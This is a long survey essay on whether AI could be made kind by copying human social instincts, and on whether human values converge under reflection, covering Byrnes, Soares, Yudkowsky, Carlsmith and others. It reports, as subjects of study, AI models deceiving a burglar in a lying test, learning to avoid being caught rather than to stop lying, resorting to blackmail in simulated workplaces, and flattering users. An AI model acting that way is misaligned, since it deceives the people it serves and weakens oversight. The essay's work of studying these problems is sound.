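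Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, without first settling which beliefs are true. This is more realistic than waiting for philosophers to agree. Großmann objects that a later version of this idea only moves the problem, because people must then agree on what makes a process fair. He is right that the disagreement doesn't go away, but people who will never agree about religion or punishment can agree on election rules. Whether their ideals would converge if they knew more and thought longer is a separate question.

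Van Lier and colleagues conclude that no choice of values will prevent every failure, and that designers should make the remaining failures tolerable. They compare this to building a playground, where the designer can't stop children from falling but can keep them from falling far or onto concrete. They argue that the remaining risk should be limited and justified, and that people should be able to reassess it later. Kazeev and Phan suggest something similar for their minimum standard. Developers would publish each version with reasons, and researchers, regulators and affected communities could challenge it. But the developer could ignore these challenges unless someone else could require a change.

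## Could an AI system be made kind by copying what makes people kind?

Developers who write down principles for an AI system still have to get it to care about them. A more ambitious approach is to find out what makes people care about one another and build something similar into a machine. Apart from language models, which learned from human writing, human brains are the only known example of general intelligence that often cares about others. A designer who knew how brains produce this care could learn from that mechanism as well as from a description of good conduct.

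Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has tried to work out the mechanism that makes people kind. He wants an account exact enough to write as a computer program and consistent with everyday experience and brain anatomy.

### From a face to a feeling

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first published in 2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, gets almost all its knowledge from experience. The innate part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows instructions set by the genes. It sends out rewards, which are signals that lead a person to repeat or avoid whatever caused them. Eating when hungry produces a positive reward, and pain produces a negative one. Reinforcement learning, a method of training AI, also uses rewards, but a programmer decides what triggers them.

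Genes can easily specify a reward for sugar on the tongue. A reward for a friend's happiness is much harder, because people have to learn what "she got the job" means, and no gene can specify in advance where a particular brain will store that knowledge. Byrnes suggests that the brain solves the problem like this:

1. Inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and the way people walk. They switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person".
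2. Other circuits learn which thoughts usually accompany the signal, and begin to trigger it themselves. A friend can then set it off from another city, just as news of a spider behind the sofa can make someone jumpy before they see it.
3. When the signal comes on, the brain stops attending to its own body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling it represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, the idea of stress becomes active, and the innate part recognises it from the person's own past stress.
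4. The innate part also registers how far the other person is a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and a friend's pain is unpleasant. With an enemy, it is the other way round.
5. The reaction is stronger when more seems to be at stake. People therefore react more to their boss's moods than to those of a neighbour they like equally well.

The last two steps amount to a multiplication. Let s be how good or bad the other person seems to feel, f how far they are a friend (negative for an enemy), and a how much seems to be at stake. The reward is then roughly

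R = a × f × s

Suppose someone is in pain, so s is −4, and a is 1. If f is 0.5, the onlooker gets a reward of −2 and will want the pain to stop. If f is −0.5, the onlooker gets a reward of +2 and will enjoy the pain. Compassion and spite come from the same circuit and differ only in the sign of f.

Byrnes thinks that this circuit also makes people want approval. It responds strongly to eye contact, and a person who makes eye contact is usually thinking about whoever they are looking at. So if Zoe's pleasure is rewarding mainly at moments when she is looking at me, I will learn to want her to be pleased with me. In *Social drives 1*, from November 2025, he names four kinds of reward that the circuit produces:

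| | The other person is thinking about me | The other person is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval: I want her to like me and what I do | Sympathy: I want her to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation: I want to pick a fight with him | Schadenfreude: I want him to suffer |

Approval matters most in his theory. He believes it rewards people thousands of times a day, often when they are alone and only imagine what a friend would think. Imagined approval would explain why people take pride in keeping rules that nobody enforces. The students in Zurich who rolled a die in private and claimed four francs when they could have claimed five fit this idea, since they had only an imagined audience to impress.

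### How much of this is known?

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his theory. He is sure of the division between learned and innate parts, the detectors, and the circuits that learn to predict them. He feels "pretty good" about the brief shift of attention in step 3. He calls the social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) still presents the theory as a sketch.

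The detectors are plausible because nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from everything else. Experiments on rats give some support to the idea of a friend setting. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats free a trapped rat only if they are on friendly terms with it. But Byrnes points out that rats could do this without reading one another's feelings, for example if they like the sound of a happy squeak. He could find no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

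In Tania Singer's brain scans, men's reward areas became more active when a player who had cheated them was in pain, which fits the change of sign. But the scans don't show where the reaction starts, and the hypothalamus contains hundreds of small groups of neurons that nobody has studied in people. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says the groups that would register friends and enemies are "not yet known to science". To look for the signal in step 1, he has suggested finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its connections lead, and studying each destination in turn.

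A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, so the wish for approval can't explain how the practice began. Byrnes answered that it may have started with ordinary clashes of interest. For example, a girl who wants pizza gets angry with her sister for demanding sushi, and everyone learns that people attack what they dislike. After that, people take anger at a liar as a sign that the angry person values honesty. This explanation is reasonable, but Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked out what makes the girl see her sister as an enemy in the first place.

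Other writers think that empathy needs no special circuit. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* presents it as a by-product of how mammals' brains learn. If a brain has learned that its own happiness is good, someone else's happiness is similar enough to seem good too. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations are not very similar, and that brains constantly learn to feel differently about things that resemble each other. For example, we learn that someone else's dinner doesn't relieve our own hunger. If empathy is a by-product, an AI that learned in a similar way might acquire some without anyone planning it, but if Byrnes is right, somebody would have to build it in.

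### Why Byrnes expects ruthless machines

An AI that could run a company for years or found a new science would need a way to find actions that work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes says the only two practical ways are to copy what skilled people do, or to have a goal and search for whatever achieves it.

He thinks the second kind of system is ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. A system that searches for the surest way to make a person happy may settle on drugging them. A system punished for lying learns to avoid getting caught, because the programmers can punish only the lies they detect. Similarly, if a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot keeps the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed keeping them.

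In Byrnes's account, people differ because their reward for approval responds to their thoughts. A clerk planning a theft that nobody could discover may feel ashamed while still planning it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), Byrnes uses this to explain why people feel that kindness and deference are natural. He says they can hardly imagine a mind without this reward because it is always present in their own.

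He argues that language models are less ruthless because they get their abilities mostly by imitating people. In early 2026, he predicted that imitation would never take them far beyond what people had already written. That prediction now looks doubtful, because language models have since found important mathematics that no human had found. These discoveries don't refute his conclusion, though, because he also said that a language model could go that far only by searching for outcomes, which would make it ruthless too.

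One reader questioned that step. A model that starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals as further training makes it better at pursuing them. It might also learn to imitate how people invent things, including their scruples as they do it. Evidence from current models doesn't clearly support either side. Models have resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces, but training them to give ethical advice has also improved their conduct in situations quite unlike the training.

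Byrnes has said that copying human drives exactly is almost certainly a very bad plan, partly because the drives may work only in someone who has a human body and grows up at human speed in a human family. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he also rejects the idea that raising an AI in a loving home would be enough, because a child's upbringing works on drives the child already has. He hopes instead that understanding the drives will let designers alter them or reach a similar result by other means. But he has "strong concerns" that even a reward for approval would fail in a very capable AI, and says nobody yet knows how to build one.

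### A different mind might not learn the same lesson

Some researchers hope that AI could acquire kindness as people seem to have done, by growing up among others who reward cooperation and punish betrayal. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued against this in 2022. Kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making them better allies. But a reputation for honesty or a mind that others could easily inspect would also attract allies. An AI under the same pressure might develop one of these instead and never come to care about anyone.

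Soares adds that human kindness is full of details that could have been different. People adopt some of a friend's aims but not all, lose patience after a certain time, and watch for some kinds of cheating more than others. A mind with different details could cooperate in a way that nobody would call kind. It might also change its values as it thought about them. Suppose an AI notices that it is considerate toward people in front of its camera but indifferent to people far away. A human philosopher might resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone, but the AI could equally well care about no one.

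One answer to Soares is that engineers don't need to repeat evolution. The accidents of prehistory affect people today only through the brains they produced, so an engineer who understood those brains could ignore the history. Another answer is that an AI that already valued kindness, and approved of valuing it, would avoid any line of thought it expected to destroy that value. Both answers are fair, but both assume the AI already has the right mechanism or value. Soares's argument is strongest against the hope that kindness will appear by itself, and weaker against Byrnes's plan to work out a mechanism and build it.

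Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a related argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. People wince when they see someone else drop a rock on a toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this began because our ancestors needed to predict one another and used their own brains as models. They imagined being the other person, and the imagined pain affected their own feelings. An AI can't do this because it has no toes or nervous system, so it must learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

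The argument is less convincing for a language model, which learns from an enormous number of first-person descriptions of pain and can continue them in the first person. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that predicting what someone in pain will write doesn't require minding that they are in pain, just as a skilled swindler can predict people well without caring about them.

They think accidents of culture also played a part. The belief that all people are equal before God helped to end slavery, and they doubt that people would have reached the same conclusion whatever their history. If universal kindness depended on a particular religious history as well as a particular brain, copying the brain would give a machine only part of what produced that kindness.

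### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

If empathy depends on a likeness between oneself and others, perhaps engineers can create that likeness in AI. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* suggests that people model themselves and others with the same circuits, and so feel for anyone they see as similar to themselves. In 2024 Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio, an American software company, tried to produce something comparable in language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether they were about the model or somebody else, then trained each model to process both prompts in a pair similarly by penalising differences between its internal activations for the two. They call this self-other overlap.

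In the main test, a burglar wants to know where to find a valuable object that the model would prefer to keep. The researchers counted how often the model sent him to the wrong room:

| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

The models lost little of their general ability. The drop in deception is large, and the method doesn't require anyone to list the lies a model must not tell. The method also worked best on the largest of the three models, which is encouraging.

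But the test measures honesty, and most people would lie to a burglar. A model could also pass by naming the room where it would look itself, without caring any more about what happens to anyone. Treating others like oneself produces kindness only in someone who cares about themselves. Overlap would make a model that is indifferent to its own fate indifferent to everyone else's too, and it's unclear whether these models cared about their own.

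Too much overlap would also be harmful. An assistant planning dinner for a user with a nut allergy has to remember that the allergy is the user's and that other guests can eat nuts. Training on useful tasks will therefore reward a model for telling people apart. Byrnes's objection to empathy by default suggests that if the model gets more reward by treating its own interests differently from other people's, further training could undo the overlap where it matters most.

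### What a faithful copy would bring with it

If Byrnes's circuit exists and an engineer reproduces it perfectly, the machine would feel most for those it saw as friends and those who seemed important, and hardly at all for strangers with nothing to offer. People already behave roughly this way, but an AI system's favouritism may affect millions of people rather than the few dozen affected by one person's.

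An AI system that copied what makes people kind would also have a reason to look away from suffering, like the shoppers who used another door to avoid the Salvation Army collectors. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists several ways to escape the discomfort of a friend's suffering without helping: thinking about something else, seeing the friend as a kind of object or an enemy, deciding they don't matter, or persuading oneself that they are fine. He finds it more puzzling that people ever face suffering. Part of his answer is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate because others admire compassion.

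The desire for approval seems to restrain sympathy in other ways too. A machine whose only goal was to make people feel good might slip antidepressants into their drinks. Most people would never do this to an unhappy friend, and Byrnes thinks this is largely because they care what the friend would think. An engineer who gave a machine sympathy without the desire for approval could end up with something much worse than a kind person.

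But wanting approval also leads people to conform, since they seek it by doing whatever the people they admire value. Byrnes says this desire can make nearly everyone follow a norm and punish those who break it, "no matter what the norm is". Many of the men in Police Battalion 101 shot civilians partly because their comrades would have despised them for refusing. An AI that wanted its users' approval would have a similar weakness, and language models already flatter their users without any such drive. People could also manipulate such an AI by pretending to be hurt.

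Spite looks like the easiest part to leave out. In the formula, an engineer would only have to keep f from going below zero, so that the machine could be indifferent to someone but never enjoy their pain. But if Byrnes is right that people punish cheats partly by treating them as enemies, a machine that couldn't treat anyone as an enemy would need another way to resist people who exploit it. Courts can punish people without hating them, at least in principle, so the problem may be solvable.

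### What psychopathy can teach

Byrnes studies personality disorders because in some people, whatever makes most people kind to their friends and family evidently doesn't work in the usual way. If researchers could find out what differs in those people, they would know which parts of the mechanism matter for kindness.

He believes that people high in psychopathy have weak rewards for both sympathy and approval, probably because little excites them, which would make *a* small in the formula. Their desire to dominate may come from a separate drive and can remain strong. A designer who treated all social motives as one drive might therefore copy the desire to dominate along with the desire for friends, or even copy it alone.

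A 2018 experiment suggests that people who score high for psychopathy are also less likely to take another's point of view automatically. Lindsey Drayton and colleagues showed 106 male prisoners a cartoon figure in a room with dots on the walls, some of which the figure couldn't see. When asked how many dots they themselves see, most people answer more slowly if the figure sees a different number, because they can't help taking its point of view. Prisoners who scored high for psychopathy slowed down less, but they were no worse than others at reporting what the figure saw.

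Some people have drawn the lesson that an AI system should automatically consider how its actions affect others, with no option to skip this step. That is sensible up to a point, but the dot test measures whether someone notices another point of view, not whether they care about it. Byrnes also warns against assuming that part of a psychopath's brain is broken. People who get little reward from thinking about others may never form the habit. If so, forcing a machine to model people's feelings would give it better information about them without giving it any reason to be kind.

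Psychopathy is also limited as a guide in a more basic way. Studies of it can show that people whose brains lack a certain component tend to be callous, but not that the same component would produce kindness in a machine that lacks everything else a human brain contains.

### Kindness with nobody to answer to

People usually show kindness among others of roughly equal strength, and Thomas Hobbes also started from this rough equality. Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people care about following and enforcing norms as ends in themselves, which lets them keep the rest more or less under control. Even a dictator depends on guards, falls ill and can lose power. No human has ever been free of all these limits, so nobody knows how kind a person would be without them.

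One commenter on Byrnes's work argued that a ruler with a superintelligent servant could make everyone's life better while giving up almost nothing, so even slight goodwill would be enough. This is a fair point, since people are much more generous when they have to give up little. But the argument also depends on the goodwill lasting and on the ruler having good judgment about what makes other people's lives better.

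A powerful AI might also be able to choose whose approval it wanted. One reader of Byrnes described doing something like this by replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional character they chose. The reader, once "pathologically selfless", began to feel proud of selfish acts and stopped reacting to the deaths of loved ones. This is only one anonymous story, but an AI able to edit itself could exploit the same weakness far more thoroughly.

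Byrnes's formula also suggests that an AI's compassion could fade even if engineers copied the circuit perfectly. He thinks that people come to count as friends partly because good things happen when they are around, and that *a* reflects how much seems to be at stake. An AI that needed nothing from people and had nothing to fear from them would have little at stake in any meeting with them, so both *f* and *a* could drift toward zero. The engineers could prevent this by fixing both numbers at a high value for every person. The AI would then care about strangers as much as friends, and about the weak as much as the strong, which no human brain is known to do.

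## Would people's values agree if everyone thought them through?

An engineer who got an AI to care about everyone equally would still have to decide what the AI should do when people want different things, or want things they will later regret. One of the oldest proposals is that the AI should work out what people would want if they were wiser, then act on what they would agree on. This can work only if people's values become more alike, or at least stay compatible, as people think them through.

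### What Fred would want if he knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

Extrapolating someone's volition means predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had developed in these ways alongside other people. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. Similarly, an AI built on this plan wouldn't learn indifference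 from a seminarian who hurried past a groaning man, provided the seminarian would disown what he did.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI would work out what everyone would want if they thought it through, and act where those wishes fit together. The strength and clarity of people's wishes would count as well as their number, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing. So if people's values failed to converge, a system that worked as planned would be harmless but of little use.

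Yudkowsky meant this only as a first step, in which people's wiser selves would choose what kind of system they wanted next. He declared part of the essay obsolete before he finished it. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he still describes a similar aim of considering all the states that people's values might settle into after reflection and acting on what has the most coherent support among them.

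Some readers objected that most people are rotten, so their extrapolated wishes would be rotten too. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who calls people rotten is comparing them with something better, and that a human mind imagined that better thing. Extrapolation is his guess at how to extract it from human minds. This is a good answer to someone who despises the whole species, themselves included, but it doesn't show that everyone who imagines something better imagines the same thing.

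Learning can also create new wishes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. With enough education, the hunter might come to care about the same puzzle, or he might become interested in theology instead. If what he ends up wanting depends on what he happens to learn first, it is hard to say which of these wishes was his all along.

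### Would other people's values be as dangerous as an AI's?

Yudkowsky has also argued that human value is fragile. An extremely powerful AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever, which he thinks would make the future worthless. The usual example of a worthless future is one in which an AI has turned everything into paperclips.

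In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what this implies about people. The argument he examines goes roughly like this:

1. An agent with enough power to rearrange the universe will consider options far stranger than anything in ordinary life.
2. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary life and disagree completely about those options.
3. So the best future according to slightly wrong values may be no better, by the right ones, than a future picked at random.
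4. Everyone else's values differ at least slightly from mine.
5. So anyone else with that much power could be about as bad for me as the paperclip AI.

Carlsmith takes some evidence for the second step from the blogger Scott Alexander. Nearly every moral system approves of giving to charity and condemns stealing from the poor, just as societies nearly everywhere praise some of the same kinds of cooperation. But pushed to extremes, Alexander says, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith also has friends who would be content with perfect experiences inside a machine, cut off from reality, whereas Yudkowsky lists loss of contact with reality among the changes that would ruin everything.

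Nate Soares expects AI systems to end up with alien goals because their minds will be a jumble of conflicting drives, and the outcome will depend on exactly how each mind resolves the conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds are like this too. Evidence corrects people's false beliefs about the world, but in Yudkowsky's view nothing comparable corrects their values.

The reasoning applies even to one's own future self. A book, a love affair or a bout of indigestion might change a person's values a little, so a thorough sceptic would trust only their present self. Carlsmith doesn't endorse this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would produce a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he says the argument needs a better account of when and why similar values diverge.

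### What a small difference costs

The second and third steps are partly a matter of statistics. Suppose that Ann gives every possible future a score U and Ben gives it a score V. Both sets of scores follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at ρ. Then

V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) × e

where e stands for everything Ben cares about that has nothing to do with Ann's score. If Ann picks the future she likes best, she isn't selecting for e, so on average it is zero, and Ben can expect ρ times her winning score. The best of a million random options scores about 4.9. With a correlation of 0.9, Ben can therefore expect about 4.4, where he could have had 4.9 by choosing for himself. If Ann searches a trillion options, he can expect about 6.4 out of a possible 7.1. He loses a tenth either way, and he is better off when she searches harder.

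Two people's scales for rating futures can be highly correlated and still behave quite differently. Suppose Ann and Ben agree exactly about every future except one in a million, which Ann rates 500 standard deviations higher than Ben does. Their scores still correlate at about 0.9.

| How the scores differ | Ben's result if Ann searches 1,000 options | If she searches the whole million |
|---|---|---|
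| Many small differences, in a bell curve | 2.9 out of a possible 3.2 | 4.4 out of a possible 4.9 |
| One enormous difference in a million | 3.2 out of a possible 3.2 | About 0 out of a possible 4.9 |

In the second row, a short search almost certainly misses the overrated future, so Ben gets exactly what he would have chosen. A full search always finds that future, which on average is worth no more to Ben than one chosen at random. Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed when a few of them are enormous. Carlsmith's argument depends on errors like these, or on a correlation that weakens as the options become stranger. People can't tell from ordinary life which row they are in, because they hardly ever meet the exceptions.

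Even the first row could mean a large loss if most of the value lies in the very best futures. If each additional standard deviation makes a future ten times as valuable, falling short by half a standard deviation loses about two-thirds of the value.

Most people who hear about the rats on heroin, including many utilitarians, take them as a sign that something is wrong with utilitarianism. People's values may therefore be more alike than the theories they use to explain them, even though the example seems to show an enormous difference between utilitarians and everyone else. One reader of Carlsmith's essay added that a person's values can refer to someone else's. If part of what Ann wants is for Ben to get what Ben wants, her idea of a good future can't drift far from his without her noticing that she has failed. This protects Ben only if Ann still cares what he wants once she no longer needs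 anything from him.

### Barnett and Byrnes on selfishness

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, objected to Carlsmith's argument. If adding powerful beings with different values to the world were bad for us, he argued, ordinary population growth would be too, since each of us has a smaller share of power among eight billion people than among 800 million. But Barnett thinks we are better off in the larger population because more people means more invention and trade. He doubted that adding billions of AI systems would necessarily be worse.

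Byrnes replied that Carlsmith was worried about someone with total power, not about neighbours. In ordinary life people's interests overlap (hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the air, for example), and most people also care about others' welfare for its own sake. He estimated that about 1% of people deal with others only for their own advantage, and said he shuddered to think of a population in which 90% did.

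Barnett answered that the world already runs mostly on self-interest. As Adam Smith observed, bakers sell bread to earn a living. Selfish people have good reason to obey the law and keep their word, because others find out about cheats and stop trading with them. Barnett guessed that if everyone became completely selfish, charitable giving might fall from 3% of the economy to nothing, but trade and law would survive. Byrnes thought trade would suffer, because businesses depend on employees and partners who don't steal even when they are sure they could get away with it.

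Barnett and Byrnes disagree partly over the word "selfish", which Barnett applies even to concern for family and friends. On the rest of their disagreement, the experiments support Byrnes about honesty and Barnett about generosity. People who roll a die in private pass up most of what they could gain by lying, which is hard to explain by fear of getting caught. But when people can avoid being asked to give to strangers, most give little, too little for any economy to rely on.

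Barnett's argument is weaker for an AI powerful enough not to fear punishment or lost trade. He accepts that things could go very badly if AI systems were warlike or banded together against people.

### People who would refuse to reflect

Yudkowsky's proposal deals well with people like Fred, who hates Steve but wishes he didn't. The researcher David Althaus worries about people who approve of their own worst traits. A small minority of people are very callous, and while some of them would change if they could, others see empathy as a weakness. If someone who admires his own cruelty became wiser, he might only become more skilled at being cruel.

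Althaus is equally worried about fanatics. A fanatical ideology typically forbids its followers to question it and treats doubters as enemies, so they may see reflection as a betrayal. It can also make suffering seem good. In a small pilot survey, Althaus found that 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. The figure is rough, and agreeing with this view is easier than acting on it, but an AI that gave people what they wanted might make acting on it easy too.

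Many fanatical beliefs depend on factual claims, such as what God commands or what some minority is plotting, and people who knew more would presumably drop the false ones. This is the best reason to hope that extrapolation would help. Althaus replies that some people would rather use a powerful AI to make the world fit their beliefs than give those beliefs up. Yudkowsky's own rules make this problem harder to solve because they let people decide which of their desires should count, so a believer could ask the AI to disregard any version of himself that has lost his faith.

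The computer engineer Wei Dai has a broader worry. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says that the vast majority of people don't care about working out what is right by careful reasoning and are playing status games instead. He thinks many AI researchers imagine other people to be like moral philosophers, who suspect their values are confused and want to correct them. Dai draws on the journalist Will Storr, who argues that people use displays of virtue to win standing in their group. Storr mentions a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since living donors mostly give to relatives and friends, who would almost certainly find out.

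If Dai is right, people who had thought for a thousand years might believe whatever their group had come to admire. Dai agreed with a reply that philosophers also seek status, in a group that awards it for good arguments. So the desire for approval can help people reason if the people they want to impress care about reasoning. Another reply was that status affects the values people profess more than the values they hold. That fits the behavior of the volunteers who flipped a coin to look fair and then ignored the result. If so, an AI that could identify the values people hold might find them more alike than they appear, though perhaps also more selfish.

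### What happens when people do talk it over

Nobody can observe people who know everything relevant and have had unlimited time to think, but researchers have studied more modest versions of this. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a weekend. The voters read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in mixed groups with moderators. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply.

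An experiment in Colorado in 2005 had the opposite result. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people from liberal Boulder talk among themselves about climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, and had people from conservative Colorado Springs do the same. Members of each group came to agree more, but the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart.

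These studies concern political opinions after a few hours or days, and people can change their minds about a policy without changing their values. Even so, the studies suggest that the effect of deliberation depends heavily on who takes part and how they discuss the issues. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model people as they would be if they had "grown up farther together". Whoever designed the AI would have to choose how people interact in the model, and that choice could determine whether their values converge.

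Argument can change moral views. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned some university students to a class on the ethics of eating meat and others to a class on charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the second. The share of the first group's campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the second group's stayed the same. But the first group was also more evenly divided on the question than the second. As a minority view spreads, disagreement grows until half the group holds that view, so growing disagreement doesn't prove that people will never agree.

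Professional philosophers have thought about these questions for much longer, and they still disagree. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, they split about evenly among three approaches to ethics, which put duties, consequences or good character first. They agreed more about some particular cases. For example, about 77% said they wouldn't enter a machine that gave them perfect experiences, and 13% said they would. Carlsmith's friends are therefore in the minority, though some philosophers still hold their view after a great deal of argument. People may find it easier to agree about what to do than about why. That would be enough for daily life, but not for an AI that had to extend the reasons to new cases.

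The history of slavery gives some reason to expect agreement. Slavery was once normal in much of the world, and now almost nobody defends it. Yudkowsky takes changes like this as a sign that people's morals improve, and expects our descendants to be horrified by something we now accept. But wars, laws and economic change helped end slavery along with argument, so we can't tell how much reflection alone would have changed people's views.

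### Can values survive an account of where they came from?

People who knew more would also know how evolution shaped feelings such as love for their own children. In an evolutionary debunking argument, this kind of history is a reason to doubt a value. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that they took the pill loses their reason for holding the belief, though it could still be true. If natural selection gave us our values without regard to what is right, learning this may remove our reason for holding them too.

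Some versions of the argument apply only to certain moral beliefs. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that evolution undermines selfish principles but not concern for everyone's welfare. Other philosophers use the argument against the desire for revenge, or the belief that humans matter more than animals. If these arguments are sound and people accept them, reflection might weaken the loyalties that divide people and bring their values closer together. But Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have made versions that apply to moral beliefs in general, and someone persuaded by those might give up benevolence along with revenge.

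Street responds that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, so there was never an independent truth that our evolved values could fail to match. This preserves morality but makes it depend on the attitudes people start with, and Carlsmith's argument relies on that dependence. Dale and Saad add that Street's response may not preserve every value, since people who learned the origins of an attitude might still decide to drop it.

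Dale and Saad worry that an AI will encounter debunking arguments, though they don't claim that these arguments succeed. An AI that ignores them may miss something people would want it to consider, but one that accepts them too easily could be dangerous. It might give up favouritism toward humans, then notice that loyalty to friends has a similar origin and give that up too. They would rather an AI changed its values too little than too much, because people can correct a delay more easily than a catastrophe.

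Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. As a test, they imagine three copies of GPT-4 playing a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show the copies invented evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad, then ask whether to kill someone for a slightly bigger budget. If the vote had to be unanimous, a single vote against would prevent the killing. However, the three copies learned from the same text, so they might all make the same mistake whatever their roles. Dale and Saad also admit that the plan suits only decisions that can wait, so it wouldn't work for driving on a motorway.

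A contributor to the online forum LessWrong takes the opposite view of evolution and proposes using it to define human values. An AI would learn what people value by studying evolutionary psychology, the science of how natural selection shaped behaviour. This definition gives clear answers to some questions, such as whether to kill everyone, but not to others, such as how to balance freedom against social order, so the AI could treat many different policies as compatible with human values.

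This proposal is more definite than asking what people would want if they were wiser, but evolution also gave people a desire for dominance and a tendency to favour their own side. When a critic pointed this out, the contributor answered that in a world with nuclear weapons, people should treat the whole species as their tribe. That is sensible advice, but it comes from reflecting on what evolution gave us and deciding to improve on it. The contributor also accepts that people's love of sugar no longer serves them well, and would ask the AI to consider what people would want if they knew more. The proposal therefore needs something like Yudkowsky's.

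### Sharing power among people who disagree

People have never had identical values, and Carlsmith points out that they get along partly because nobody has enough power to impose theirs on everyone. One of his readers imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of good food and doesn't care whether others starve. Each person would be a terrible dictator, but they could all support building an AI that feeds everyone. They don't need to control the AI as long as it takes account of what they want.

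Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, think full agreement is unlikely. If there is a moral truth, it may be too strange to motivate people, and if there isn't one, people who start with different views will probably reach different conclusions. They put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds that if only a narrow range of futures is very good, people will have to aim for one to reach it.

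Trade works because people want different things. Suppose two groups each control half the resources a future civilisation can reach. One wants long, comfortable lives for its own members and needs only 1% of its half to provide them. The other wants as many happy people as possible, wherever they live. The first group could give the second most of what it doesn't need in return for better medicine, and both would be better off by their own standards without agreeing about ethics.

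But bargaining also rewards threats. Anyone willing to create suffering can blackmail a group that hates it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such threats could cancel or outweigh the gains from trade. Althaus notes that merely selfish people make tolerable trading partners, since they don't mind if others do well. People who want their enemies to suffer are much harder to deal with, because they are bargaining for the suffering itself.

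Another way to share power is to give everyone a separate world to run as they like. When a researcher suggested this to Dai, Dai asked what would stop someone from filling their world with copies of their enemies to punish. The researcher would forbid copying existing people without their consent, but accepted that someone could still create new people to dominate. In 2004, Yudkowsky had already rejected starting from individual wishes, because the programmers would have to get the rules for how people affect one another right on the first attempt. He also doubted that a baby's wishes, taken literally, would include growing into an adult.

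Replacing one all-powerful AI with several that compete doesn't solve the problem either. If none of them cares about people, and people have nothing to offer them, the AIs may make peace with one another and leave people out. Carlsmith concludes that those who care about a good future need enough power to protect it, but not enough to rule. Babies, animals and people not yet born have no bargaining power, so under any such arrangement their welfare would depend on how much the others cared about them.
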